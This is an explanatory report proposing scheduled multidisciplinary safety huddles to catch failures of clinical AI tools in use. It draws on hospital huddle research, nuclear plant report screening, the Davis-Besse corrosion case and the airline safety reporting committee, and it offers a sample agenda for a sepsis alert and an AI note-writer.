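# Regular multidisciplinary reviews for monitoring AI systems in use

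## What a regular safety review is, and why it is proposed for AI systems in use

A regular safety review is a short, scheduled meeting with a fixed agenda at which people from different disciplines look for safety problems in the work they share. They report what has gone wrong, nearly gone wrong or run late since they last met, and agree who will deal with each problem. Hospitals call their version a safety huddle and usually hold it daily for at most 15 minutes. Nuclear plants, airlines and online services hold comparable meetings. Researchers and health organisations now propose parts of the practice for artificial intelligence (AI) systems already in daily use.

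*Optimising paediatric afferent component early warning systems*, a review of how hospitals notice that a child is getting worse, defines a huddle as a multidisciplinary meeting at a set time, where members discuss specific risks and plan how to reduce them. In *Proactive huddles to reduce missed nursing care*, ward nurses held huddles twice a day except at weekends. Each huddle had a limit of 15 minutes and took about five on average.

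### Practices that people confuse with it

Jones, Crowe and colleagues (2019) point out in *The impact of post-fall huddles on repeat fall rates* that health professionals commonly use "huddle" for any team meeting after an event, including the debrief after a patient's fall. Regular reviews take place at a set time, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, so results from post-fall huddles do not apply directly to them.

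Huddles are also confused with shift handover, because the two often happen at the same hour. At handover, the outgoing clinician gives the incoming one responsibility for each patient and detailed information about that patient. *Structured shift huddle training and its influence on nurses’ knowledge* (Abdel Wahab, Fakhry and Saad, 2026) describes the huddle as a brief scan for risks that affect the whole team, and says it should complement handover, not replace it.

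The table compares the regular review with these and other practices. A near miss, in the first row, is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, either because someone caught it or by chance.

| Practice | When it happens | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | On a fixed schedule, often daily | Problems, near misses, delays and worries from everyone present | Tasks with named owners, and questions for more senior staff |
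| Shift handover | At each change of staff | The condition and needs of each patient, or the state of each open task | A transfer of responsibility |
| Automated monitoring | Continuously or at set intervals | Logged inputs, outputs and outcomes in bulk | Trends and alerts |
| Incident reporting | After someone notices an event | One person's account of that event | A record, and sometimes a notice to a regulator |
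| Case review | Later, for a selected event | Records, logs and recollections of that event | An explanation and a list of corrections |
| Audit | At long intervals | Policies, records and samples of practice | Findings on whether the organisation follows its rules |

Some of these practices are new or rare for AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that safety audits of AI systems and of the organisations that run them are not common. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of case review for clinical AI that borrows from the conferences where surgeons discuss complications and deaths.

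### What an AI system in use consists of

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. An AI system in use includes a particular version of the model and its settings, the interface where people see its output, any tools it can operate, and the work it is part of. According to Mui and colleagues, a failure may depend on the wording of a request, system instructions that the user never sees, the source data or the design of the screen. They add that the same output can be harmless in one clinic and dangerous in another, depending on the user's expertise and whether anyone checks it.

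A system can therefore start to fail even if nobody has retrained the model. One cause is an update to the surrounding software. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) warns that frequent software updates may alter the risks of a clinical tool, and advises hospitals to require vendors to point out any version change that could affect patients. Sometimes the vendor also replaces the model without renaming the product, even though the hospital has changed nothing. Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, says that systems built on large language models are frequently revised in this way.

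The input data can also change. A tool that performed well on last year's patients may gradually do worse as the hospital begins to serve a different population, a decline called drift. The interface matters because people act on what they see. If a redesign moves a warning from the first screen to the second, fewer users will read it, even though the tool's output is the same.

Users change their habits too, usually by checking the AI's output less. Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* reports on a panel where Michael Pfeffer, the chief information officer of Stanford Health Care, said that doctors increasingly trust AI and will not check every summary it produces. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine said at the same panel that people are bad at staying vigilant over algorithms. A tool with a constant error rate can therefore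 do more harm in its second year than in its first, because users catch fewer of its errors.

Mui and colleagues describe an invented case in which such parts combine. A new patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks her doctor to refill her methotrexate, which patients with this disease take once a week and which can kill them if they take it every day. Her old records list the dose but no schedule, and her pill bottle is labelled "daily". The AI tool recommends a daily refill with routine monitoring. The model should have flagged the danger, but the gap in the records, the wrong label and a doctor who might accept the recommendation are also parts of the system, and a hospital could correct several of them without changing the model.

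### The gap that monitoring and reports leave

Hospitals look for failures like this one mainly through automated monitoring and voluntary incident reports. The argument for adding a regular review meeting is that it can cover what both leave out.

Suppose a hospital tracks how often its doctors override an AI recommendation, and the rate rises from 4% to 7% in a month. The hospital cannot tell from this figure alone whether the cause is an update, a new group of patients or a badly placed button, or what to fix. As Mui and colleagues describe, monitoring can pick up aggregate changes in performance or in the data, but it rarely explains why a particular case failed. It can also miss an individual case, since a single methotrexate refill would not shift the average.

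Many organisations do not monitor their AI systems well. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), finds that most AI tools now used in radiology lack robust performance monitoring. Where monitoring exists, it is mostly staff reviewing a small, hand-labelled sample after the fact. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) considers that the standard measures do not fully suit tools that write text, and that best practice for these tools is still developing. Leeds Teaching Hospitals, which has piloted continuous monitoring of radiology AI, describes confusion over whether vendors, clinicians or IT teams should be responsible for it. These problems are at least as much a reason to improve monitoring as to hold review meetings. If monitoring were excellent, the only remaining gap would be the lack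 of explanation for individual cases.

Incident reports describe individual cases, but about half of patient safety events of all kinds go unreported, according to US Office of Inspector General data cited in TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026). AI adds further difficulties. Joyce and colleagues explain that patients mostly cannot see the AI tools involved in their care, so their complaints may never mention them. Clinicians may also not know that a tool influenced a decision, or may attribute its error to something else. When someone does file a report, the form usually doesn't ask for the facts an investigator needs, such as the input, the exact output and the model version.

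In a survey by ECRI (2026), an American patient safety nonprofit, 35% of respondents were unsure whether they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, even though most were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Another 31% had seen one, and 34% had not. Nine percent reported an AI error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey had only 124 respondents, and ECRI published it while asking hospitals to send it more reports.

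Critics also say that reports come late. This claim rests mostly on reasoning about how reporting works, not on measurement. Someone has to notice a problem, connect it with the tool and find time to write a report, and the tool keeps running meanwhile. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes a speaker who says that an AI error can recur across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognises it.

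A regular review would address the problem by asking everyone, every day, and by bringing together people who know different parts of what happened. In the methotrexate case, a pharmacist mentions that she stopped a daily prescription yesterday. The doctor remembers that the wording came from the AI draft. The technology owner, the named person responsible for the system's technical operation, knows that records from outside clinics have been arriving without dosing schedules since last week. They might never have filed reports, but together they have a probable cause and a reason to check other patients.

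That sequence is hypothetical, and it works only if the doctor knows that the AI tool wrote the draft. The 35% in ECRI's survey who were unsure would be just as unsure at a huddle. A meeting can combine what different people have noticed, but monitoring is still needed to find errors that nobody noticed.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) makes a similar proposal. It recommends easy channels for reporting near misses, protected ways to escalate a problem to someone with more authority or expertise, and set routines for turning observations from the field into new tests, interface changes and guidance. A regular review can provide such a routine. The recommendation is based on how other high-risk fields learn and does not depend on whether the meetings are daily or weekly.

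### High-reliability organisations and situation awareness

The other fields in question are mostly the ones that scholars call high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. Commercial aviation and nuclear power are the usual examples. The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew five principles from them, which Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, set out for hospitals:

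- **Preoccupation with failure:** staff treat a small anomaly as a possible sign of a new threat, however long ago the last accident was.
- **Reluctance to simplify:** they look for the differences between problems that seem alike.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** the people closest to the work report any departure from what they expect.
- **Commitment to resilience:** everyone assumes that errors will happen and tries to catch and contain them early.
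- **Deference to expertise:** in a new situation, the decision goes to whoever knows most about it, whatever their rank.

A huddle gives staff a time and place to practice most of these principles. The clearest example is sensitivity to operations, which some hospital managers also want for AI. Jeff Gautney, chief information officer of the Chicago health system Rush, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems* that hospitals need front-line staff to stay alert and speak up when an AI tool starts to go wrong. Resilience is harder to achieve through a meeting. *A conceptual model of mindful organizing for effective safety and crisis management* lists resilience and deference to expertise among the abilities that contain trouble once it has begun, and these abilities depend on what people do after the meeting ends.

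Chassin and Loeb, who worked at the body that accredits most American hospitals, concluded that hospitals could not directly adopt the methods of high-reliability organisations. They knew of no well-documented blueprint for making an unreliable organisation reliable. Another reason, particularly relevant to AI, was that if every hospital worker suddenly began to report every unsafe condition, the reports would overwhelm the hospital's capacity to fix anything. A hospital that asked its staff to bring every odd sentence from an AI note-writing tool to the morning huddle would probably be overwhelmed within days.

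The theory of situation awareness is narrower and describes what the people in the meeting are meant to achieve. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels, which *An Eye Tracking Based Framework for Safety Improvement of Offshore Operations* summarises as perception (noticing relevant cues), comprehension (working out what they mean together) and projection (predicting what will happen next). For an AI system, perception might be noticing that three nurses each received duplicate alerts. Comprehension would be realising that the duplicates all began after Monday's update, and projection would be expecting that the night shift will soon start to ignore alerts altogether.

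Hospitals have based huddles on this model. *Huddling for high reliability and situation awareness* (Goldenhar, Brady and Sutcliffe, 2013) studied a children's hospital that held daily huddles at three levels, for units, managers and senior leaders. The summary in ECRI's *Huddling Improves Situational Awareness among Hospital Staff and Leaders* (2013) lists the aims as identifying emerging risks, placing them in context, and making specific predictions and plans. These aims are close to Endsley's sequence.

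A competing explanation of why huddles might help comes from *Health care huddles*, which draws on observation and interviews in three health care settings. It suggests that huddles make time for conversation, improve relationships and strengthen the culture of safety. If that is the main reason they help, the agenda matters less than whether the same people keep attending. A hospital would then gain more from adding an AI item to an existing huddle than from setting up a separate meeting of people who don't know each other.

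### What organisations have tried with AI so far

The routine for AI combines some parts that hospitals have tested without AI and others that nobody has tested. The short scheduled meeting has been studied, although Abdel Wahab and colleagues report that most of the research consists of before-and-after comparisons without a control group. A multidisciplinary team for AI tools is standard advice. In its toolkit, the American Medical Association (AMA) asks for at least a clinical champion, a data scientist or statistician who knows the tool, and an administrative leader. Joyce and colleagues describe how staff at Duke Health in North Carolina can flag AI involvement on an ordinary safety report, which brings AI specialists into the hospital's review of that event. That process is already in use, but it begins with a report, so it has the same weaknesses as reporting. The case review that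 Mui and colleagues propose has so far been tested only on five invented cases, which two of its own authors classified.

As of October 2026, searches of medical databases, preprints, the news and the open web turned up no trial or field report of a huddle devoted to AI systems, though a hospital may well run one under another name or have published nothing about it. The closest precedent concerns ordinary software. O'Reilly's *EHR safety concerns uncovered, addressed with daily huddle* describes how staff at a new Texas hospital met daily in 2013 to catch problems with its electronic records system. At University Hospitals, an American health system that is expanding its use of AI to predict safety risks, staff look at a dashboard of risk data during the safety huddle, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Safety huddles, but more actionable*. Their attention in that meeting is on the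 patients, not on whether the software is right.

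## How a short safety meeting runs

Most hospital huddles follow the same order. Staff report the problems of the last 24 hours, then the risks they expect in the next 24, and then what has happened to problems from earlier meetings. If something needs a longer discussion, a smaller group takes it up afterwards. The Joint Commission (2023), which accredits most American hospitals, recommends this outline for a 15-minute stand-up meeting. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) wants outpatient surgery centres to finish in 10 minutes. AHRQ's *Daily Huddle Component Kit* has nearly the same agenda but ends with a last call for concerns and a few announcements.

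The meeting can be this short because people gather the information beforehand. VUMC News' *Daily briefing keeps Children's Hospital operating smoothly* (2013) describes a 1:35 p.m. huddle at Vanderbilt's children's hospital. The representatives go round their own areas first, so they arrive knowing what to raise. At AnMed Health, a health system that the Joint Commission gives as an example, many units hold their own huddle at 8 a.m., and 64 clinical and operational areas join a call with the chief executive at 8:30.

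### The last 24 hours

The first item covers what went wrong, what nearly went wrong and what ran late. In a large huddle, each department usually reports in turn. *The Development of a Daily Comprehensive and Multidisciplinary Health Care Leadership Huddle* (Bonnette, Smart and colleagues, 2020) includes the script that the Mayo Clinic's regional health system uses for five hospitals and their clinics in Wisconsin. Each reporter says what problems the department has, what staff have done about them and whether the department needs help. A department with no problems still has to say so. In the 2018 pilot, 17 departments reported and the meeting usually took 7 to 10 minutes, or about half a minute per department.

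Requiring an answer helps because an open question may get none. In an interview with IHI, someone who helped introduce a hospital-wide huddle recalled asking "Any safety issues?" and hearing nothing. Staff then stopped the organisers in the corridor to describe major problems. The interviewee said people needed time to trust the meeting, so a better script would probably have solved only part of the problem.

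Many huddles also ask for good catches, which are errors that someone noticed in time. At the Texas hospital that met daily about its new records system, a good catch could earn $25 once a supervisor approved it, according to O'Reilly. The hospital's chief medical officer, William Rayburn, thought the supervisor's recognition mattered more than the money.

With AI tools, good catches may be the most useful part of this item. A doctor who deletes a wrong drug from an AI-drafted note has prevented an error, but she has little reason to file an incident report about a ten-second edit. Joyce and colleagues suggest thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for flagging outputs that look wrong or strange. Someone could bring the previous day's thumbs-down reports to the huddle, so doctors wouldn't have to remember each correction.

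### The next 24 hours

The second item covers anything that could cause trouble before the next meeting. The Joint Commission's examples include new procedures, new equipment, short supplies, bad weather and planned downtime of the electronic health record. For an AI system, the list would include a vendor's update, a change to the software that supplies the data, and the first day of use on a new ward.

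Planned changes belong in the meeting because even changes to ordinary software can disrupt patients' follow-up. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, which examined investigations from the US Veterans Affairs health system, describes a case in which an upgrade to the records software lost patients' recall appointments. In another case, a clinician had changed the settings to be notified only of abnormal test results. One test had no cutoff for "abnormal" in the system, so the clinician never received its abnormal result.

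A huddle the day before might not have prevented either failure. In the first case, someone would have had to mention the upgrade and someone else to think of the appointments. It therefore helps to ask, for every planned change, which work depends on the software and who will check that work the next morning.

### Separate discussion and the written record

The chair has to stop most discussions before they start. The Texas hospital's huddle heard an average of 13 concerns a day, which leaves at most about 70 seconds for each in a 15-minute meeting. AHRQ's *Module 2*, a set of notes for people who train staff to run huddles, says that the huddle is not the time for significant discussion. If a problem needs more discussion, the chair should have it written down and take it up afterwards with the people concerned.

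Some hospitals sort problems by size at this point. *The Daily Operational Brief* (2018) describes a children's health system that separates "quick hits" from "complex issues", with senior leaders checking progress on the complex ones every two weeks. Bonnette and colleagues report a similar division in Wisconsin, where the huddle resolved 94 significant issues in the first four months, such as a shortage of critical drugs, and sent 28 larger ones to committees.

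The written record can be simple. AHRQ suggests a wall board where staff cross out items during the day. In Wisconsin, each open item in an action log has one person responsible for it until it is resolved. *Feasibility and implementation of a daily safety brief at a children's hospital-in-a-hospital* (Chang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2026) describes minutes in a shared online document that contains no patient data.

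A log of AI problems should also record the tool, its version, the time, and where the exact output is saved, since the same tool may behave differently next week. Investigators can use a reference to an incident report to find the patient's record, so the minutes don't need to name the patient.

### The report back on earlier items

For the last agenda item, the person responsible for each open problem says what has happened since the previous meeting. At the hospital that Chang and colleagues studied, staff return to each problem at the end of every huddle until they have resolved it or passed it to a higher-level meeting.

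*Integration of a Lean Daily Management System into an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* describes a team overseeing antibiotic use that replaced its hour-long monthly meeting with a weekly 15-minute huddle. When a software report that the team relied on malfunctioned, the team checked on the repair at each huddle. The repair took too long, so the team escalated the problem and then got it fixed. Under the old schedule, the team might not have discussed the delay for a month.

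Without this item, people in a huddle may end up only exchanging news. Jennifer Gonzalez, a nurse specialist at University Hospitals, told Becker's Hospital Review that her organization's huddles were good for sharing information but that there was "a true gap" when it came to action. The Joint Commission warns that staff will lose trust in the meeting if leaders don't follow up on what they hear.

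### The Texas huddle and its new records system

The closest precedent for a regular review of AI is the huddle at Baylor Scott & White Medical Center in College Station, Texas. The hospital opened in August 2013 and started using its electronic health record at the same time. Its leaders expected trouble because the staff, building and software were all new. Menon, Singh and colleagues later analysed the huddle notes from the first year in *Safety huddles to proactively identify and address electronic health record safety* (2017).

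The huddle met every weekday, chaired by a member of the hospital's leadership. On an average day, 30 to 40 people came from clinical departments, administration and information technology (IT). The study gives the length as 15 minutes in its description of the method but about 20 in its discussion of limitations, and O'Reilly also gives about 20. People first reported serious concerns and good catches from the previous 24 hours, then concerns about the next 24. The chair finished by asking whether any patient in the hospital would rate it below 9 out of 10. Small groups stayed behind for problems that needed more discussion. The quality improvement department followed up on unresolved problems, and its work was reported at a later huddle.

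Two researchers read the notes of 249 huddles and marked every concern that involved the records system at least in part. They found 245 among 3,270 safety concerns, or 7%, which is about one per meeting. The researchers sorted them into four types:

| Type of concern | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The technology worked incorrectly | 102 | 41.6% |
| The technology did not work at all | 63 | 25.7% |
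| A function was missing | 41 | 16.7% |
| A user made an error | 39 | 15.9% |

Lost or delayed data accounted for 65 of the 245 concerns. In one case, the system failed to display a pain assessment that staff had already reviewed. Staff also reported other kinds of problems, such as orders not appearing on the new unit's screens when patients moved. During one period of downtime, the software put a drug on hold and a patient missed a dose on the way to the operating room. In another case, the default value on an epidural label was wrong by a decimal place. The supplier's software also changed a procedure in newborn intensive care without notice, so two pharmacists had to sign off.

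The records system accounted for 12.6% of all concerns in the first three months and about 7% in the last three. The drop looks like a new system settling in, but it is weak evidence that the software became safer, because the total number of concerns rose during the year as staff became more comfortable speaking up. The system's share could have fallen even if the number of software problems did not. The early peak is still a reason to begin a review on the day an AI tool goes live, when people know least about it.

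Menon and colleagues compare their 7% with two collections of incident reports, in which earlier researchers had found that information technology accounted for only 0.1% and 0.2% of reports. They think speaking up in a meeting is easier than filling in a form. The comparison cannot show how much easier, because one collection is a national database of reports on all kinds of medical devices, where records software would be a small share anyway. Rayburn, a co-author, also told O'Reilly that differences in how people reported the problems ruled out a direct comparison.

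He was more convincing about what the huddle added to the usual IT process, in which each user sends in a ticket and one technician sees that user's problem. In the huddle, staff from the emergency department and the intensive care unit could hear that they had the same problem.

The study shows that staff can regularly raise software problems in a general safety huddle, but not that this made patients safer. It covered one hospital, had no control group, and did not measure whether the huddle prevented any harm. The researchers relied on one person's notes, could not check whether the concerns were valid, and often could not tell what had caused them. Nobody from the software vendor attended, although some of the problems may have come from the product's design. The researchers also suspected that people would be less willing to mention serious events in front of 40 colleagues.

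The result is also difficult to apply to AI because many of the Texas problems were easy to see, such as a missing order or a screen that did not load. An AI-written note with a false statement looks like any other note. A huddle with the same people and agenda could therefore find a smaller share of AI errors, and nobody has measured how much smaller.

A second precedent comes from western Canada. *Clinical Informatics Team Members' Perspectives on Health Information Technology Safety* (Recsky, Rush and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of 15 to 20 people who supported clinical software outside hospitals. The team began holding safety huddles and analysing reported events that involved a computer. Ten members later said in focus groups that they had become less inclined to blame users and more curious about what else had gone wrong. They also complained of having too few reports to learn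 from. The researcher who ran the focus groups had helped design the process and had worked in the team for two years, which may have made members less likely to criticise it.

### How long a problem waits for the next meeting

The Texas and Wisconsin huddles met on weekdays, while Vanderbilt's also meets on weekends and holidays. The difference matters because an AI system that runs day and night can fail at any time.

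Suppose a failure is equally likely at every moment of the week. If the huddle takes place at the same time every day, the average wait for the next one is 12 hours and the longest is 24. If it takes place only on weekdays, 72 hours pass between Friday's meeting and Monday's. About 43% of failures occur in that gap (72 of the week's 168 hours), and their average wait is 36 hours. The average for the other 57% is 12 hours, so the overall average is about 22 hours. With a weekly meeting, which is common at online services, the average wait is 84 hours.

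| Schedule | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day, every day | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Twice a day on weekdays (11:30 a.m. and 7 p.m.) | about 16 hours | 64.5 hours |
| Once a day on weekdays | about 22 hours | 72 hours |
| Once a week | 84 hours | 168 hours |

The second row uses the ward nurses' meeting times from *Proactive huddles to reduce missed nursing care* and assumes a two-day weekend. A hospital that already meets every weekday would shorten the average wait more by adding meetings on Saturday and Sunday than by adding a second meeting each weekday. The Joint Commission advises hospitals to start with Monday to Friday and expand to seven days later.

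These waits matter because an AI tool keeps producing outputs in the meantime. For example, a sepsis alert warns staff when a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection. If an alert that normally identifies eight patients a day stops working, it will miss an average of four before the next huddle if huddles are held daily, about seven if they are held only on weekdays, and 28 if they are held weekly. These figures are optimistic because they apply only if somebody has noticed the failure by the time the meeting starts.

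A problem therefore cannot wait if it could seriously harm someone before the next huddle. For clinical AI, this includes at least the following:

- A sepsis alert, or another tool that staff rely on for urgent care, has stopped or is running late.
- A wrong drug, dose or allergy from an AI tool has reached a signed note, an order or a patient.
- An output has appeared in the wrong patient's record.
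- The same dangerous error has affected several patients, and nobody knows how many more there are.
- Someone without permission may have gained access to the tool or its data.

Staff need a number they can call at any hour about these events, and the person who answers needs the authority to switch the tool off. In Texas, staff took urgent problems directly to executives and the safety officer. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals decide in advance how they would pause an AI tool and what staff would do without it. Staff should still report the event at the next huddle, because other departments may need to check their own patients.

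A meeting that is only hours away can help with a less urgent problem. The chief executive of the Wisconsin region told Bonnette and colleagues that a surgeon had called him at 6 a.m. about a serious problem with patient flow. He knew that the right people would be at the huddle at 8:30, and they had a plan by 8:45.

### A sample agenda for two AI tools

The example agenda below is for a hospital that uses a sepsis alert and an AI note-writer, which drafts the doctor's notes from a recorded conversation with the patient. It adapts the hospital agendas described above, and nobody has tested it. A hospital with a daily huddle could add the questions about the two tools to its existing agenda.

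| Minutes | Item | What the chair asks |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Opening | Who is missing? Is anything urgent still going on? |
| 1–4 | Sepsis alert, last 24 hours | How many alerts were there, and how many are usual? Did any arrive late? Did staff treat anyone for sepsis without an alert? |
| 4–7 | Note-writer, last 24 hours | What did doctors have to correct before signing? Did any wrong statement get into a signed note? Were any drafts late? |
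| 7–9 | Next 24 hours | Will a vendor or the IT department change anything? Will new wards or new staff start to use a tool? If a tool goes down, does everyone know what to do without it? |
| 9–12 | Earlier items | What has each responsible person done since the last meeting? What is holding them up? |
| 12–14 | Separate discussions | Who needs to meet about today's problems, and when? |
| 14–15 | Reading back the record | Who is responsible for each item, and when will they report? |

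The chair asks for the number of sepsis alerts because staff have no event to report when a tool fails silently. Ward staff may assume that a night without alerts was simply quiet. An automatic check should detect a complete stop within minutes and page someone, but the daily count can reveal a smaller drop. The technology owner should bring the number to the meeting so no one has to look it up there.

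This agenda will miss some gradual problems. Joyce and colleagues point out that sepsis models may underestimate the risk for patients who are not white, and so produce fewer alerts for them. With eight alerts a day, no one at a huddle could see this difference. The hospital would have to compare the groups over months. Staff could then report the result at a huddle and assign someone to make the correction.

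Suppose a clinic nurse reports at Tuesday's meeting that two of the note-writer's drafts listed a drug the patient had stopped taking, and that the doctor removed it both times. The technology owner mentions that the vendor updated the tool on Monday. The chair asks the technology owner and a pharmacist to meet at 10 o'clock and check a sample of the notes doctors have signed since Monday, and she doesn't let the group debate whether the update is to blame. The log entry includes the tool's version, the location of the two drafts and the technology owner's name.

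At 11 o'clock they find a signed note with the same error. They call the urgent number without waiting for the next huddle, and the hospital pauses the note-writer while staff check the remaining notes. On Wednesday, the technology owner tells the huddle how many notes were wrong and which clinics have corrected them. The item stays open until the vendor fixes the fault and the hospital tests the new version.

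## Comparable reviews in nuclear plants, airlines and online services

The chair of a hospital huddle has only seconds to decide which problems need a longer look. At nuclear plants, a separate committee makes that decision from written reports its members receive beforehand. In the US airline programme, the regulator and the employees' representatives sit on the committee with management. Large online services review their software once a week. Their reviews are the closest to AI monitoring in subject matter, because their software also changes constantly.

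### Nuclear plants: condition reports and screening

A condition report is a short written notice that something at a plant is not as it should be. Anyone who works there can file one, and plants deliberately keep the threshold low. In *Best Practices in Identifying, Reporting and Screening Operating Experience* (2008), the International Atomic Energy Agency describes an electrician who finished a job on a pump motor and noticed hours later that a chisel was missing from his kit. It was on the motor casing. It had caused no harm, but he reported the lapse, and the plant could add his report to a database that shows whether such lapses are becoming more common.

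Staff usually report problems to their supervisor, on paper or through the plant's intranet. Some plants also have drop boxes for anonymous reports. The IAEA advises managers to watch how often people use the boxes, because many anonymous reports may mean that staff do not yet trust the promise of no blame. It also wants everyone who reports a problem to hear what the plant decided to do about it.

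Such a low threshold produces far more reports than a plant can investigate, so plants first screen the reports, sorting them by significance. Chassin and Loeb feared that hospitals would also get too many reports to investigate.

At plants that screen reports by committee, each department first rates its own reports and suggests how much investigation each one needs. Committee members receive all the reports in one package the day before they meet, then confirm or change the ratings at the meeting. A senior manager chairs the committee, whose members together know operations, maintenance, radiation protection, safety rules and human factors (the study of how people make mistakes at work). The IAEA recommends a group because one person might dismiss something important. Many committees meet weekly, but plants with a lot of reports may screen daily, and a committee can meet immediately after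 an important event.

The committee decides how deeply to analyse each event, how urgent it is and who is responsible for the next step. A serious event gets a full root cause analysis. Most minor ones get only a code in the database, so that staff can look for trends.

An event's rating depends on what could have happened as well as what did. In one of the IAEA's examples, an operator meant to test a steam valve on a reactor unit that was about to start up, but he closed the valve on another unit that was running at full power. The controls for both units were on the same platform. He noticed the mistake and reopened the valve within seconds. The IAEA rates this as a significant near miss because the mistake could have shut the reactor down.

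In another example, a technician was loosening a nut on a pressurised valve and stopped when he ran into a problem, which turned out to be the pressure pushing the valve stem out. The IAEA gives this event routine priority and asks only for trend analysis. Another committee might have rated it higher, since the technician was working on a part that could have shot out. Screening depends on the committee's judgement even when there are written criteria.

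A hospital could use the same method for AI errors. If doctors report 40 wrong sentences from an AI note-writing tool in a week, the huddle cannot discuss them all. The technology owner and a pharmacist could rate the errors the day before, bring the huddle the three that might have harmed someone, and file the rest by type and software version.

### How the reporting programme failed at Davis-Besse

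In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. Corrosion had gone through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed for the purpose, still held back the cooling water. The workers found the cavity partly by luck, when a tube they had been repairing tipped to one side.

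The tube was one of the nozzles through which the control rods enter the vessel, and it had cracked and leaked. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When leaked water evaporates, the acid stays behind and can corrode steel.

The plant had a reporting programme, and its staff had been documenting the signs for years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists them in its *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*:

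| Period | What staff found | What the plant did |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Rust-coloured acid deposits on the lid, of which they could inspect only 50 to 60% | Kept the report open for nearly three years, then closed it partly on the assumption that dry acid would not corrode the steel |
| 1998 | More deposits, a larger share of them red or brown | Blamed old leaks from joints above the lid |
| 1998–2001 | Acid on the coolers that control the air temperature around the reactor | Cleaned the coolers 28 times |
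| 1999–2001 | Acid and rust in the filters of the monitors that detect leaks | Installed extra air filters, moved the sampling points and asked the NRC to relax a rule on shutdowns, which it did |
| 2000 | "Mountains" of deposits, and a new leak from the lid noted on a checklist | Removed only some of the deposits and never completed the checklist |

Davis-Besse therefore shows the risk of relying on more reporting alone. Staff had filed reports, but the plant misjudged them, partly because engineers wrongly believed that the acid would dry on the hot lid and do little damage. They took the brown colour of the deposits as a sign of age, when it came from rusting steel. Much of the industry also expected the acid to do little damage. Tests had shown that acid from a leaking nozzle could eat away about four inches of steel a year, but few people at the NRC knew the results. At that rate, the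 acid would go through the lid in about 20 months, less time than the 1996 report stayed open.

The plant also treated each symptom as a separate job. As soon as the coolers were clean, the engineer responsible for them requested the next cleaning. Other maintenance staff began to plan their own work around these cleanings. Three reports dealt with the clogged leak monitors, but none listed a leak as a possible cause of the clogging. One did include a plan to look for a leak, but no way to check that anyone carried it out.

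Production pressure made this worse. Staff inspected and cleaned the lid only during refuelling shutdowns, and the schedule influenced how much cleaning they did. Managers classed removing acid as decontamination, which had a lower status than safety work. The NRC also criticises the managers for a lack of questioning.

A screening committee that compared the reports might have noticed that the deposits grew between 1994 and 1998, although the joints that supposedly caused them had stopped leaking or leaked very little. According to the NRC, this strongly suggested a leaking nozzle. But the committee's members would probably have shared the belief that dry acid was harmless. A meeting of people with the same false belief is likely to confirm it, so someone has to ask what evidence would show the accepted explanation to be wrong.

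An NRC inspection team similarly concluded that the plant's acid programme, which required both cleaning and inspection, was not carried out well enough to find the leak. The company took until 2009 to satisfy the NRC that it had corrected its organisational problems.

The NRC now tells its inspectors to look for several signs that were present at Davis-Besse. Under *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2026), the inspection procedure in force since September 1, these signs include repeated work orders for the same problem, decisions to keep using a faulty part as it is, and loosened standards for acceptable equipment. Inspectors may also attend the plant's meetings. If a department files few reports, they are to consider whether its threshold for reporting is too high.

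The NRC has reduced one of these checks. Under its 2023 procedure, a team spent about 250 hours at a site every two years. A team now spends 64 to 81 hours every three years, which cuts the average from about 125 hours a year to between 21 and 27. These figures exclude the yearly follow-up of selected problems, for which the new procedure allows 90 to 110 hours per site.

The coolers have a plausible equivalent in AI. Suppose an AI note-writer keeps listing a drug that patients no longer take, and doctors delete it each time. After a few weeks they stop thinking of the deletion as a correction, and nobody mentions it at the huddle. The chair could therefore ask once a month which corrections have become routine. Automatic limits may not catch such a problem. At Davis-Besse, leakage from unknown sources rose about tenfold in late 1998 but was still below the legal limit.

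### Airlines: the event review committee

The Aviation Safety Action Program lets employees of US airlines and repair stations report safety problems, including their own mistakes, without the usual risk of punishment. Pilots, mechanics, flight attendants, dispatchers and ramp workers can take part if their employer has joined. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the rules in a circular, *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020).

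An event review committee considers every report. It has one member from the company's management, one from the employees' union or other group, and an FAA inspector. A programme manager sends them the reports before the meeting, with names removed if the programme chooses. The committee may interview the people involved, and then decides whether to accept the report and what to do about the problem.

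The members decide by consensus, which means that each must find a decision acceptable, even if they don't think it is the best one. This works only if each member is free to decide without asking a superior. The FAA warns that a programme will fail if the company, the union or the FAA itself overrules its own representative. If the members cannot agree on a report about a possible rule violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept it.

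Since 2018, US law has presumed that a voluntary report is acceptable. The committee still excludes reports of reckless conduct and of intentional violations, with a narrow exception for emergencies in flight. It also excludes events outside the person's job and anything that appears to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. It may exclude a repeated violation that it has already tried to correct. A late report may still be valid, and lateness doesn't count against a report that is the only evidence of the event.

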